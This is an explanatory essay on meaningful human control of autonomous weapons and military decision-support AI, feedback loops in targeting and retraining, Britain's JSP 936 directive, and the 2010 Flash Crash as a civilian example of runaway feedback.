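# Human control over autonomous military systems, and what happens when their outputs become their inputs

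## Human control, the system lifecycle and feedback loops

The long debate over human control of autonomous military systems is about what people must understand, decide and be able to stop when armed forces hand part of the fighting to machines. Governments, armies, lawyers and campaigners mostly agree that people must keep control, but they disagree about what control consists of, which machines it covers, and when in a machine's life someone must exercise it. Feedback, an older and more technical subject, is what happens when a system's output returns to it as input. The two subjects overlap wherever a military system acts on, or learns from, information it helped to produce. British defence policy, which calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in military AI, touches on both.

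### Weapons that select targets and software that suggests them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This wording is close to the definition in the United States directive on the subject. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on military robots, calls the directive's definition the most commonly cited but notes that none is universally accepted. One example of such a weapon is a warship's close-in gun, which in automatic mode fires on an incoming missile if the missile's speed and course match a stored profile.

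The definition of an autonomous weapon does not require AI. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, counts landmines as crude autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) focuses on how the weapon is triggered. A person switches it on, and after that something in the surroundings sets off each strike, so the person cannot know in advance exactly what it will hit, or when, or where. This is tolerable for a ship's gun on the open sea. Armed forces mostly aim such weapons at missiles, radars and warships, keep civilians away from them, and have an operator watching who can call off the attack. The ICRC worries that armed forces are relaxing these practices.

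A decision support system gives people analysis or recommendations but applies no force itself. For example, software might compare the daily movements of thousands of people with those of suspected fighters and give an intelligence officer a list of names. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, distinguish these systems from autonomous weapons by how harm occurs. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks the civilian unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by a decision support system hurts nobody until a person believes it and acts on it.

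That extra step is sometimes a safeguard, and the ICRC accepts that well-designed decision support may reduce harm to civilians. But decision support also covers more of the targeting process than autonomous weapons do. Blanchard and Bruun divide that process into setting goals, finding and listing targets, carrying out the attack, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons operate only during the attack, whereas decision support can be used before, during and after it. The ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) similarly finds that decision support is currently used in planning, in targeting and in evaluating the effects of attacks. Software may therefore help to choose a target and then help to judge whether the choice was good, which forms part of a feedback loop.

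The same system can also switch between the two kinds. The American Patriot air defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an automatic mode, in which it fires by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that a system's configuration and orders can determine which kind it is, and that its hardware alone may not.

### Where "meaningful human control" came from

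In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". This promise was in tension with a doctrine note his ministry had published in 2011. In the note, the ministry described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area and reports what it finds to a supervisor, and said it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data. The ministry thought this would be legal if the system could properly assess the principles of the law of war.

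Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by a British campaign group that works on legal controls on weapons, set the two statements side by side and called for a firmer standard, meaningful human control over individual attacks. Somebody always sets some parameters for a mission, so "human control" in the loosest sense rules out nothing. Article 36 therefore listed three requirements. The people responsible need information about the target area, why anything in it has been identified as a target, and the weapon's likely effects. An operator has to start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack have to be accountable for the outcome.

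The phrase "meaningful human control" spread faster than agreement on what it meant. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, observed in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* (2014) that people were already dropping the words "over individual attacks". Without those words, it is unclear whether the phrase refers to control over a weapon, its critical functions or each use of it. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) credited Article 36 with the first use of the phrase and warned that without a definition it risked becoming "a pleasant-sounding catchphrase".

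Horowitz and Scharre consider a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range, with seconds to decide, relying entirely on sensors and computers. Computers then guide the missile. They think this pilot has meaningful control. If they are right, control cannot require a person to see the target or steer the weapon. It must instead depend on a conscious and informed decision, enough knowledge to judge whether the attack is lawful, a tested weapon and a trained operator.

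The fullest early statement came from Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes of Article 36, who wrote a briefing for diplomats meeting in Geneva in April 2016. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, start from two premises:

1. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control whatsoever.
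2. A person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense.

The first premise is about autonomous weapons. The second goes further and applies to decision support, because under it a human's approval is not enough to establish control. Roff and Moyes derive their elements of control from these two premises: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the setting; timely human action and a chance to intervene; and accountability. In their account, a weapon may not move from one attack to the next without a new human order. They admit that nobody has fixed how large or how long a single "attack" may be, and they treat the word "meaningful" as a sign that states still have to negotiate what human control requires.

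### Tracking and tracing

Diplomats have not defined "meaningful human control", so engineers cannot design systems to meet it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) tries to define it using a philosophical theory of responsibility, in which a person controls an action when the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. The paper extends this theory to processes that run partly through machines and derives two necessary conditions for control.

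The first condition is *tracking*. The system's behaviour has to vary with the human reasons that matter in the situation, and with the facts on which those reasons depend. Suppose a commander would cancel a strike if children were at the target. The system has to detect correctly whether children are present and behave differently in the two cases. One right answer proves little, because the condition concerns what the system would have done if the facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier had learned to detect snow, so it failed when shown a husky in snow.

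The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person involved in the design or use of the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. This condition can fail even when everyone acts in good faith. Suppose the programmers know the system's limits but assume that commanders will make the moral decisions, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the system because they lack adequate training. Nobody then satisfies the condition, because no single person has both kinds of understanding.

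On this account, a person at the trigger is not enough for control and may not always be necessary, since a commander who understood the weapon and confined it to the right operation could remain in control from a distance. Control doesn't guarantee decent conduct either, since a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack meets both conditions and is plainly to blame. The tracking condition has a real weakness: it refers to the "relevant" reasons but leaves separate moral argument to settle whose reasons those are. Two governments could therefore endorse the conditions and disagree about every weapon they applied them to. Still, the conditions give readers something to check, which the phrase alone did not.

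### Decisions across the lifecycle

If responsibility can trace back to a designer, control begins long before a weapon reaches a battlefield. The lifecycle of a system runs from policy and design to retirement. Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, in *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*, use an invented case to show that moral decisions fall at several stages. Attackers keep driving cars full of explosives at the gate of a military base in a city. The base commander installs rapid-fire guns that can stop a car inside a marked zone once a guard gives the order. Following such a gun through its whole life, one finds at least these decisions:

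- **Policy:** defence chiefs decide whether their forces may use guns of this kind at all.
- **Design:** engineers decide which sensor readings count as an attacking car.
- **Testing:** an examiner decides in which conditions the gun works acceptably. Those conditions are its *operational design domain*.
- **Training:** an instructor decides when a guard is fit to operate it.
- **Use:** the guard decides whether to fire at this car.
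- **Review:** an investigator decides whether the last car it hit was in fact attacking.
- **Retraining:** a data team decides which recordings, with which labels, go into the next version of the software.
- **Retirement:** a commander decides that the attackers' methods have changed too much for the gun to stay.

The engineers' choices determine which cars come to the guard's attention, and the investigator's verdict may determine what the next version of the system learns, but public debate concentrates on the guard.

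### Two meanings of "loop"

In military usage, a person is *in the loop* if they must approve each action, *on the loop* if they watch and can intervene, and *out of the loop* if the system acts without their approval or supervision. *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a British teaching card made with the defence ministry's science laboratory, adds several more positions and points out that none of them means much until someone specifies the loop. Its example is the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and launches the missile, which flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, finds the target and works out the interception. The pilot is in the loop if the loop is the decision to launch, but out of it if the loop is the final approach.

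Engineers also use "loop" to mean a path from a system's output back to its input. In an *open loop*, the output does not return directly to the source of the input. In a *closed loop*, the output changes the next input. This distinction does not depend on whether a person is involved. Suppose an officer approves every name that targeting software generates, a clerk enters the approved names in a database of suspected fighters, and the following week the software searches for people who resemble those in the database. This system has a person in the loop in the military sense and is also a closed loop in the engineering sense. A landmine is the opposite case, because nobody is in the loop when it explodes and nothing returns to it afterwards.

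A thermostat works in a closed loop. It measures the room's temperature and switches the heater on or off accordingly, so its output, heat, changes its next input, temperature. A heater on a timer is an open loop because it runs from six to eight regardless of the temperature. Suppose someone briefly opens a window and the room falls 2 degrees below the thermostat's setting. If the thermostat corrects half of the remaining gap in each pass round the loop, the error shrinks to 1 degree, then 0.5, then 0.25. The *loop gain* is the factor by which each pass multiplies a disturbance, here 0.5. With a gain of *g*, a disturbance *d* becomes *d* × *g*ⁿ after *n* passes.

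If a thermostat is wired backwards, warmth turns the heating up. With a gain of 1.2, each pass around the loop multiplies the error by 1.2, so a room 2 degrees too warm becomes 2.4 degrees too warm, then 2.9, and after ten passes more than 12. This is *runaway feedback*. The error grows when the gain is above one and shrinks when it is below one. *Feedback*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, finds the same threshold for the system it analyses. Delay can cause problems even in a correctly wired loop, because a heater that acts on an old reading keeps heating a room that is already warm.

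Feedback is often useful, and much military equipment would not work without it. An autopilot measures the aircraft's heading, corrects it and measures again. A missile that stopped updating its course would miss a target that turned. Heijnen and colleagues base their whole method for human control on feedback, linking loops for governance, design, development and operation so that people can use experience in the field to correct the rules and the design.

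A closed loop can be trustworthy if it includes an *independent check*, which is evidence about whether an output was right that does not come from the system that produced it. In a thermostat, the thermometer provides this check because it measures the air rather than relying on the heater's settings. If the thermostat instead inferred the temperature from a log of how long the heating had been on, it would register a warm room after an hour even with a window open in winter.

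### Three paths by which outputs return

The most direct path from a system's outputs back to its inputs runs **through the world**. The system acts, its surroundings change, and its sensors detect the change. This works well in missile guidance, but problems start when the surroundings include people or other systems that react. Drivers who have learned how the gate guns behave, for example, will approach differently. The ICRC warns of unforeseen interactions with other weapon systems, including the enemy's, and two automatic systems that respond to each other form a loop that neither designer planned. Even accurate sensor readings can mislead on this path, since a radar that shows more enemy aircraft does not show whether one's own patrols provoked them. The loop may also run faster than a supervisor can follow.

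A system's outputs can also come back through the records it later reads. Blanchard and Bruun describe all the parts of such a loop, though not the loop itself. In their account, the phases of targeting feed into one another in both directions, and software can nominate a person because his pattern of life correlates with that of other suspects. If one of those suspects is in the database by mistake, people whose pattern of life resembles his will look suspicious too.

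Suppose the database wrongly lists ten innocent people, and each wrong entry leads on average to *g* more, where *g* is the loop gain. If *g* is below one, the total approaches 10 ÷ (1 − *g*), which is 20 people at a gain of 0.5 and 100 at 0.9. At a gain of 1.2, the number grows until there is no one left for the software to compare.

If an officer reviews each new name and strikes out a quarter of the wrong ones, the gain falls from 1.2 to 0.9 and the total levels off at 100 innocent people. If the officer catches half, the gain falls to 0.6 and the total to 25. If the officer approves every name, the gain stays at 1.2 and the review has no effect. People do tend to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it, which is known as *automation bias*. A person in the loop can therefore damp a closed loop, but only by using knowledge that the software did not supply.

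The slowest feedback loop runs through retraining. Suppose a recognition model labels trucks in drone footage as rocket launchers, and hurried crews leave the labels uncorrected. If that footage is used to train the next model, the new model learns the same mistake. The ICRC is most concerned about weapons whose learning changes their behaviour after activation, because nobody can then foresee what they will strike; it regards such weapons as probably indiscriminate by nature. Retraining between operations is less alarming, since people can test the new version before they release it. But the test is only as reliable as the labels used to score it, and if the old model supplied those too, the new model will score well by repeating the old model's errors.

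## The British directive: context-appropriate human involvement and open-loop systems

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (Ministry of Defence, June 2022) sets out Britain's policy on military AI, from office software to weapons. The ministry does not rule out putting AI in weapons, but it opposes any system that lacks "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" across its lifecycle. It gives two examples of such involvement for a weapon that selects and attacks targets. A person might supervise the weapon in real time, or might set limits on its operation beforehand and leave it to work within them. The ministry allows the second approach because supervision can be too slow. A ship under attack by hypersonic missiles may need defences that detect the threat and open fire faster than anyone could react.

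The campaign group Article 36 had wanted an operator to start every individual attack by a positive action. Under the 2022 policy, it may be enough for an officer to mark out a patch of sea and switch a gun to automatic. That seems reasonable when missiles are the only likely targets, but doing the same over a town would be very different, and the policy leaves that distinction to case-by-case judgement. In Article 36's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*, British members of the Stop Killer Robots campaign considered it significant that the government recognised a line at all, but complained that the policy lacked detail.

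In September 2022, a member of the House of Lords asked how officers would get guidance on which weapons and practices were acceptable. Baroness Goldie (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons*, answered for the ministry that officials were still exploring how to deliver the policy, and that their work would include "further elaboration" of context-appropriate human involvement. For particular weapons, she pointed to the reviews that military lawyers carry out under Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which establish whether British forces may lawfully use a weapon. The 2022 policy had also promised ethical standards beyond the law, but officers did not yet have a working version of them.

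### Involvement as the means, control as the end

The working version is Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), a directive that all Ministry of Defence staff must apply to AI from first concept to disposal. The ministry had issued it internally by May 2024, according to its *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024). The public version of Part 1, the ministry's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), is dated November 2024.

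The 2022 policy used both "meaningful" and "context-appropriate" to describe human involvement. In the directive, the ministry instead bases its policy on meaningful human control, "exercised through context-appropriate human involvement", which makes involvement the means of achieving control. The strictest wording is in footnote 7, where the ministry insists on "context-appropriate human involvement throughout the AI-lifecycle which achieves meaningful human control". This control must cover a system's effects as well as its operation.

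The word "achieves" makes the footnote's test demanding. Suppose the guard at the military base must approve every shot at an approaching car, but has half a second to do so and sees only a red square on a screen. The guard is involved but has no real control, so the arrangement fails the test. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, call this "nominal" control, a term from the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. They work at the ministry's science laboratory but do not speak for the ministry. They accept that limits set in advance may be the only feasible form of control when communications fail or an attack comes too fast. They argue that people must then think through the moral and legal contingencies beforehand, and that more of the burden falls on the earlier stages of the lifecycle.

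The directive does not define meaningful human control, however, so a team has no agreed test of whether its human involvement achieves it. A project must still set out where people are involved and who is accountable in every agreed context of use (paragraph 58). It must analyse which functions belong to people and which to the machine, and show that people remain in control of the effects (paragraph 125). It must also put measures in place that limit the system's behaviour, for example by area, time or function (paragraph 75). An inspector could read the resulting documents for the gate gun and ask why half a second is enough.

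The government's other statements of the idea are weaker. In a reply to a House of Lords committee, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI*, it said that meaningful human control "must always be considered" across the lifecycle, but a team can consider control without achieving it. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a progress report, explains context-appropriate involvement by describing the human "as the accountable actor" with legal obligations in a particular role. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, this covers much of tracing, since it identifies a person who answers for the outcome. It leaves out tracking, since a commander can be fully accountable for a weapon that cannot tell whether children are present.

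The ministry also declines to list acceptable and unacceptable systems because, in its view, compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. The same concept could therefore comply or fail depending on choices made anywhere in the lifecycle. The ministry accepts that a concept might be impossible to make compliant but thinks this unlikely. Under British policy, a weapon's technical description is never enough to determine whether it complies, so each project has to show that its own system does.

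### What the open-loop footnote describes

The Ministry of Defence sorts systems that contain AI into two classes. Robotic and autonomous systems are physical platforms that typically move, such as drones. Digital systems take in data and output information to a person or another system. The ministry acknowledges that the distinction between the two classes is blurred.

In paragraph 35, on robotic and autonomous systems, the ministry warns that the more autonomous a system is, the less room it usually leaves for people to make decisions "within the control loop". Teams must take this into account, and footnote 7 is attached to that sentence. The demand for control also covers software that only advises people, because in paragraph 49 the ministry applies the same formula to AI-based systems generally.

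In paragraph 37, the ministry describes digital systems as often more "open loop" in nature. In an open loop, according to footnote 8, the AI's output is "not fed directly back into the system providing the input". Suppose an intelligence database supplies records to a program, which writes a summary for an officer. The database is the system providing the input, so the loop is open as long as the summary goes to the officer and not into the database.

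Paragraph 37 is descriptive, and neither it nor its footnote requires anyone to keep a loop open. A team whose software wrote its summaries straight into the database would not break any rule in the paragraph. The phrase "often more" compares digital systems with robots, whose movements change what their sensors pick up next.

The ministry is concerned here about errors that people fail to notice. A digital system's output is typically not physical, so its mistakes may be more subtle, and a language model that gives a wrong but credible answer may mislead an operator into a poor decision. If a drone misjudges its height, the next altimeter reading or a crash reveals the error. But a summary that places a militia in the wrong village looks just like a correct one. An open loop doesn't protect against such errors and may make them worse because, as with the heater on a timer, the program gets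 no feedback to correct it.

The word "directly" also excludes output that a person returns to the source. If the officer copies the summary into the database the next morning, the system is still open loop on a literal reading of the footnote. But the next summary will draw on the last one, and if that summary placed the militia in the wrong village, the database now contains a record supporting the error.

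Digital systems are unlikely to stay as separate from weapons as paragraph 37 implies. *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes*, by the British campaign group Drone Wars, reports that the ministry has committed £1.8 billion to its Digital Targeting Web up to 2030. It also includes a description of a network in which AI manages data from any phone, ship, vehicle or database and supports decisions such as ranking targets and allocating them to weapons. If the weapons' sensors then added to the same pool of data, the software's outputs would affect its later inputs. Paragraph 82 of the directive anticipates part of this problem by requiring teams to consider "inter-system emergent effects and cascaded failures", in which a fault in one system causes faults in others. This is the closest the directive comes to addressing runaway feedback, although a cascade need not return to the system where it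 began.

Elsewhere the ministry treats closed loops as ordinary engineering, which would be hard to reconcile with a ban on feeding a system's outputs back into it. Its diagram of the machine-learning lifecycle shows a cycle in which teams train a model, release it, monitor it and often collect new data for the next round. Paragraph 135 covers models that keep learning while in use, and recommends that teams plan how to control them. Paragraph 131 suggests training in which people and AI learn from each other's behaviour, provided that someone assures the behaviour of each team.

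### Rules that apply when data comes back

The binding rules on returning data are spread across the later chapters, and most of them mainly concern data quality or testing. The Ministry of Defence uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended good practice, which is to be followed as far as possible.

| Paragraph | What teams have to do | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Label products made with the help of AI | Must |
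| 42 | Identify other sources, and their provenance, where AI advises an operator | Should |
| 58 | Re-examine how people exercise control when the context of use changes | Must |
| 158 | Produce separate training, test and verification data | Must |
| 158 | Draw those sets from relevant sources and maintain them independently | Should |
| 159 | Check that the parts of a divided dataset resemble the whole | Should |
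| 160 | Collect verification data separately from training data, where possible | Should |
| 161 | Assure and record provenance from collection until the AI takes the data in | Must |
| 163 | Take care to validate synthetic data with regard to how the AI reads it | Should |
| 172 | Test existing as well as new behaviours after an update | Must |
| 179 | Monitor whether conditions still fit the operational design domain | Must |
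| 180 | Monitor the AI's performance at an appropriate rate | Must |
| 180 | Have a subject expert check outputs behind important or risky decisions | Should |
| 181 | Have processes for continued assurance where people will modify the AI | Must |

How much these rules help depends on which of them a team follows. Suppose developers are building a successor to the recognition model that labels trucks in drone footage as rocket launchers. They have 10,000 frames labelled by the old model, including 400 in which it called trucks launchers. They divide the frames at random into 8,000 for training, 1,000 for testing and 1,000 for verification, which gives them the separate sets that paragraph 158 requires. They compare the parts with the whole, as paragraph 159 recommends, and find a good match, because about 4% of the labels are wrong in every set. A new model that repeats all the old model's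 mistakes would then score 100% on verification, while one that recognised every truck would score only about 96%.

Paragraph 160 would prevent this if followed. Verification data from soldiers who had inspected the vehicles up close would provide an independent check and reveal the mistakes. But the paragraph is only a recommendation ("should"), and "where possible" weakens it further. The directive does describe verification data as data for a separate team, but that team will reach the same wrong answer if its data has the same wrong labels.

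As the table shows, the ministry's compulsory measures are mostly separation, record-keeping, monitoring and repeat testing. It only recommends seeking evidence from outside the system, whether from fresh data, other sources or an expert. For returning data, the stronger requirement should be for outside evidence, because without it an error can appear to confirm itself.

The compulsory rules still help, because a thorough provenance record under paragraph 161 would show that the old model had written the labels. What a team must do next is less clear. Paragraph 157 recommends that teams demonstrate the accuracy of their labels but gives no standard to compare them with. Paragraph 163 calls for care with synthetic data because an AI may respond to features that a person would not, as the wolf classifier responded to snow. But real footage with machine-written labels is not obviously synthetic,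 so a busy team could decide that the paragraph does not apply.

Retesting has a similar gap. The ministry wants tests after an update to catch "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses an old ability while learning a new one, and drift, a gradual change in behaviour. Both are changes from the previous version. A regression test, which checks that whatever worked before still works, could easily miss the truck error because the previous version made it too.

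Monitoring is the most likely way to catch such an error, if somebody finds out what the vehicles really were. It can also detect a change in the surroundings. If the attackers at the base switch from cars to motorcycles, the gate gun is outside its operational design domain, and under paragraph 179 someone must be watching for that. If the commander moves the gun to a harbour, paragraph 58 requires reassessing how people control it, because a guard who had enough time to decide at the gate may not have enough on the quay.

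An expert who looks only at the software's display adds little to it, so paragraph 42 could matter more than its position in the directive suggests. The ministry says the purpose of identifying other sources is to learn how much the AI influences the operator. It does not mention catching errors, but a team that followed the paragraph would be able to catch some. The request for the provenance of those sources is especially useful, because a second database that copied its entries from the first cannot independently confirm them.

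The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record a meeting that December at which the ministry's outside advisers warned that AI could narrow people's opportunities to influence its output. Panel members wanted more emphasis on ways for a person to disagree with the machine. They also raised the problem of tracing many small uses of AI that together inform a larger decision, and of recording how people had checked them.

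Paragraph 40, on labelling, ought to help with tracing. A label on a document lets later readers and training teams avoid mistaking AI output for separate confirmation. The ministry followed this rule in the directive itself, noting that an "AI/Human partnership" supported the production of the cover page and foreword. Its practice elsewhere looks less orderly. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, used a freedom of information request to show that the ministry does not track such use centrally and leaves individual staff to verify AI output. This does not prove a breach, because the directive requires labels rather than a central register and excludes common office tools where the resulting material carries low risk. But without a register, nobody can easily find every document that drew on a faulty output.

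### Who approves a system

The amount of scrutiny a project receives depends on its ethical risk. Under the Ministry of Defence's rules a team must assess this risk at the outset, and again when a material change alters the picture. It combines impact and likelihood into one of five ratings, which determine who has to approve the project:

- **Critical or severe:** the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior officials, or ministers by exception.
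- **Major:** a body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the committees for joint requirements and investment approvals.
- **Moderate or minor:** the part of the ministry that runs the project, which can delegate the decision to its ordinary business processes.

Teams must refer AI that contributes to physical force, as well as novel and contentious uses, to the ministry's AI policy unit where the ethical risk warrants ownership at the top of the department. If a system in operation behaves outside acceptable bounds, its users must withdraw it until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it.

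The rating is weak because it uses residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards are in place "and working as intended", and a human reviewer is one of those safeguards. In the earlier example of the database of suspects, a reviewer who caught half of the new errors held the number of innocent people to 25, while one who approved every name had no effect. A team that assumes its reviewer will work as intended will base its rating on the figure of 25. If automation bias then proves strong, the project will have gone to a lower level of approval than it needed, and the senior officials who might have asked about the reviewer will not have seen it.

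The ministry put its framework for scoring risk in Part 2 of the directive, the guidance, which it planned to develop during 2024. *Supporting Resources*, a page from a teaching tool made with the ministry's laboratory, lists Part 2 as an ethical risk assessment toolkit that is not available to the public, so outsiders cannot check how the ministry scores risk. Another page of the tool, *The UK's AI Principles*, directs project teams to a "Five Question Primer" in an appendix to Part 2.

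### Missing thresholds and optional routes

In Part 1, the Ministry of Defence does not set an error rate, a number of tests or a minimum time for a person to decide. It declines to provide a scale of dependability and asks for confidence "commensurate with the reliance placed upon" a system. Teams must define their own performance targets. This is defensible, since the directive covers personnel software as well as weapons and no single figure could suit both. But that does not explain why the ministry set no figures for narrower classes, such as software that nominates targets.

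*Beyond accuracy* (2026) examined 37 British and European Union documents on assurance for AI in public services and found that, like British defence, they expect testing and oversight but leave important choices about measures and thresholds to providers and public bodies. The study's opening experiment shows what a concrete check can involve. A language model sorted 1,200 questions to the prime minister into 21 policy topics, under eight configurations and with five unchanged repeats, and the results were compared with labels that people had assigned. The human labels provided an independent check, and the repeats showed whether the model's answers were consistent.

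The ministry comes closest to setting a standard when it compares an AI system with whatever the system replaces. If software plans vehicle routes that people used to plan, the risk of failure should be no greater than it was before. This comparison works for routes, but it works badly when the software does far more of the task than people ever did. Suppose analysts used to nominate 50 targets a year and got five wrong. If software now nominates 5,000 a year with the same 10% error rate, the number of wrong nominations rises from five to 500.

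The ministry also recognises that some AI cannot meet some requirements, and lets teams adapt the rules ("tailoring") if they assess and manage the extra risk. Older systems should comply as far as possible. The cover note describes the directive as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Organisations that fall short are to understand the risk and plan how to comply, but the note sets no deadline. This is hard to reconcile with a definition of "must" as compulsory, because a commander who missed a mandatory requirement could correctly point out that the ministry had expected some people to miss it.

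The directive still has some value. Teams that tailor it leave a record of what they omitted and why, which is more than existed in 2022, and a rigid rulebook written in 2024 would have become outdated. But the protection the directive gives depends heavily on how well the people applying it understand AI, and on whether anyone above them reads the record.

### Progress since 2024

Seventeen defence organisations, ranging from the Army to the UK Hydrographic Office, have each appointed a responsible AI senior officer, who submits a yearly statement of ethical assurance. In its summary of the first statements, the Ministry of Defence judged that implementation was "at a formative stage" and that the organisations were still closing gaps in skills, data management and governance. More than half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, while a minority reported that they were not yet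 using AI. The ministry concluded that the level of governance matched the level of AI activity, but this conclusion rested on the organisations' assessments of themselves. The senior officers do not test or certify systems, so the reliability of their statements depends on the evidence that technical teams send them. Of the reported gaps, weak data management matters most when a system's outputs become its inputs, because nobody can exclude the system's old labels from new training data without knowing which ones they are.

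*AI Assurance in UK Defence*, published by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow in June 2026, systematically reviews the directive's requirements and identifies eight areas of difficulty. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, these include evidence management, human-AI interaction and ethics. One area is whether a project's evidence and argument are adequate, which is hard to judge without thresholds. Cockburn and Farrow regard the directive as a foundation that still needs better methods, guidance and organisational skills. They analysed the directive's text, so their work can show where a conscientious team would get stuck but not how often teams do.

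In 2026 the Defence AI Centre, the ministry's technical hub for AI, published an *AI Practitioner's Handbook* that broadly follows the lifecycle. Burges Salmon, a law firm that advises suppliers, considers it an important indication of how the ministry expects them to design AI and supply evidence about it. Contracts have been slower to change. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the American think tank CSIS, points out that a model can test well and then fail six months into service because the data or the enemy has changed. It finds that the directive's duties to monitor performance and to keep assuring modified models do not yet translate into concrete contract terms. If a supplier has no contractual duty to hand over data or retest a model, the ministry may be unable to do what the directive requires of it.

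The ministry promised to review the directive at least every two years, so the November 2024 version was due for review by November 2026. By early December 2026 the ministry had not published a revised version of Part 1 or Part 2. A review may be under way, since officials told the ethics panel in December 2025 that the ministry's approach to AI needed refreshing and that they were looking for ways to strengthen the policy on responsible use.

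Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, describe an agreement of August 2026 that lets Britain train its military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. They call for mandatory testing and for transparency about how the ministry deploys AI. Under paragraph 113 of the directive, the responsible senior officer must be satisfied that foreign data meets British policy. For combat footage, that should include checking who or what labelled it and whether anyone later confirmed the labels.

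Confirmation is also a problem in Britain's own operations. Writing for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) criticises the ministry in *Autonomous military targeting* for failing to record civilian harm. A commander who monitors a targeting system under paragraph 180 needs such records because they are the main evidence from outside the system of how often it picked out civilians. Without them, a wrong nomination can be recorded as a success.

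## Two runaway loops outside the military: stock trading in 2010 and predictive policing

Armed forces seldom publish enough data for outsiders to trace a feedback loop step by step. Civilian records are better, because exchanges log every trade and researchers can obtain police crime reports. This section uses such records to examine two loops. In 2010, a computer program sold into a falling stock market for about twenty minutes. Crime-forecasting software can send police back to the same districts for years. In both loops, the software can follow its rules correctly and still go wrong, because its earlier outputs have altered the data it uses.

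### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then largely recovered in little more than half an hour, an event people now call the Flash Crash. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated it. Their staffs published joint findings that September, which are the core of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

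The market was already volatile that day and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies, so selling it protects an investor who owns shares against a further fall. According to the joint report, as quoted in an LSE blog post, the company left the selling to a program. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the volume that the whole market had traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

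Traders often use a volume target to place a large order. It limits the seller to a small share of trading, which should keep the sales from overwhelming the buyers, and the program slows down when trading is thin. But the rule depends on heavy trading meaning plenty of buyers, which was not the case on 6 May. The program's own sales counted towards the volume it measured a minute later, and so did every trade that other people and programs made in response.

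Many of those responses came from high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long. They bought at first, which slowed the fall in price, and then sold what they had bought, which sped it up. Since hardly anyone else was buying, they sold largely to one another. The CFTC and SEC staff found that in 14 seconds shortly after 2:45, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. Traders call this a "hot potato" effect. The economist Pete Kyle, in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, concludes that it sharply increased trading volume, which sped up the selling program and probably increased the program's temporary effect on the price.

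The program sold about 35,000 contracts in its first 13 minutes. If it kept to its 9%, the whole market traded around 390,000 contracts in that time, or 30,000 a minute. The E-mini began the hour at about 1142 points, fell as low as 1056 and ended at about 1113, according to CME Group, which runs the exchange. It lost 7.5% and regained two-thirds of the loss within the hour. Traders who profit from price gaps between markets bought the cheaper futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

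At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The safeguard takes effect when pending orders would move the price too far at once. After trading resumed, the price steadied and began to climb. This sequence does not prove that the pause caused the recovery, but it plausibly could have, because nobody could pass contracts around during the pause and buyers had time to place orders. Five seconds is a long time for a program that trades in fractions of a second, though it leaves a person very little time to think.

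After the pause, the selling program went on selling for more than five minutes while the price rose. The rule that had contributed to a crash at 2:44 did not prevent a recovery at 2:48, because other traders responded to it differently.

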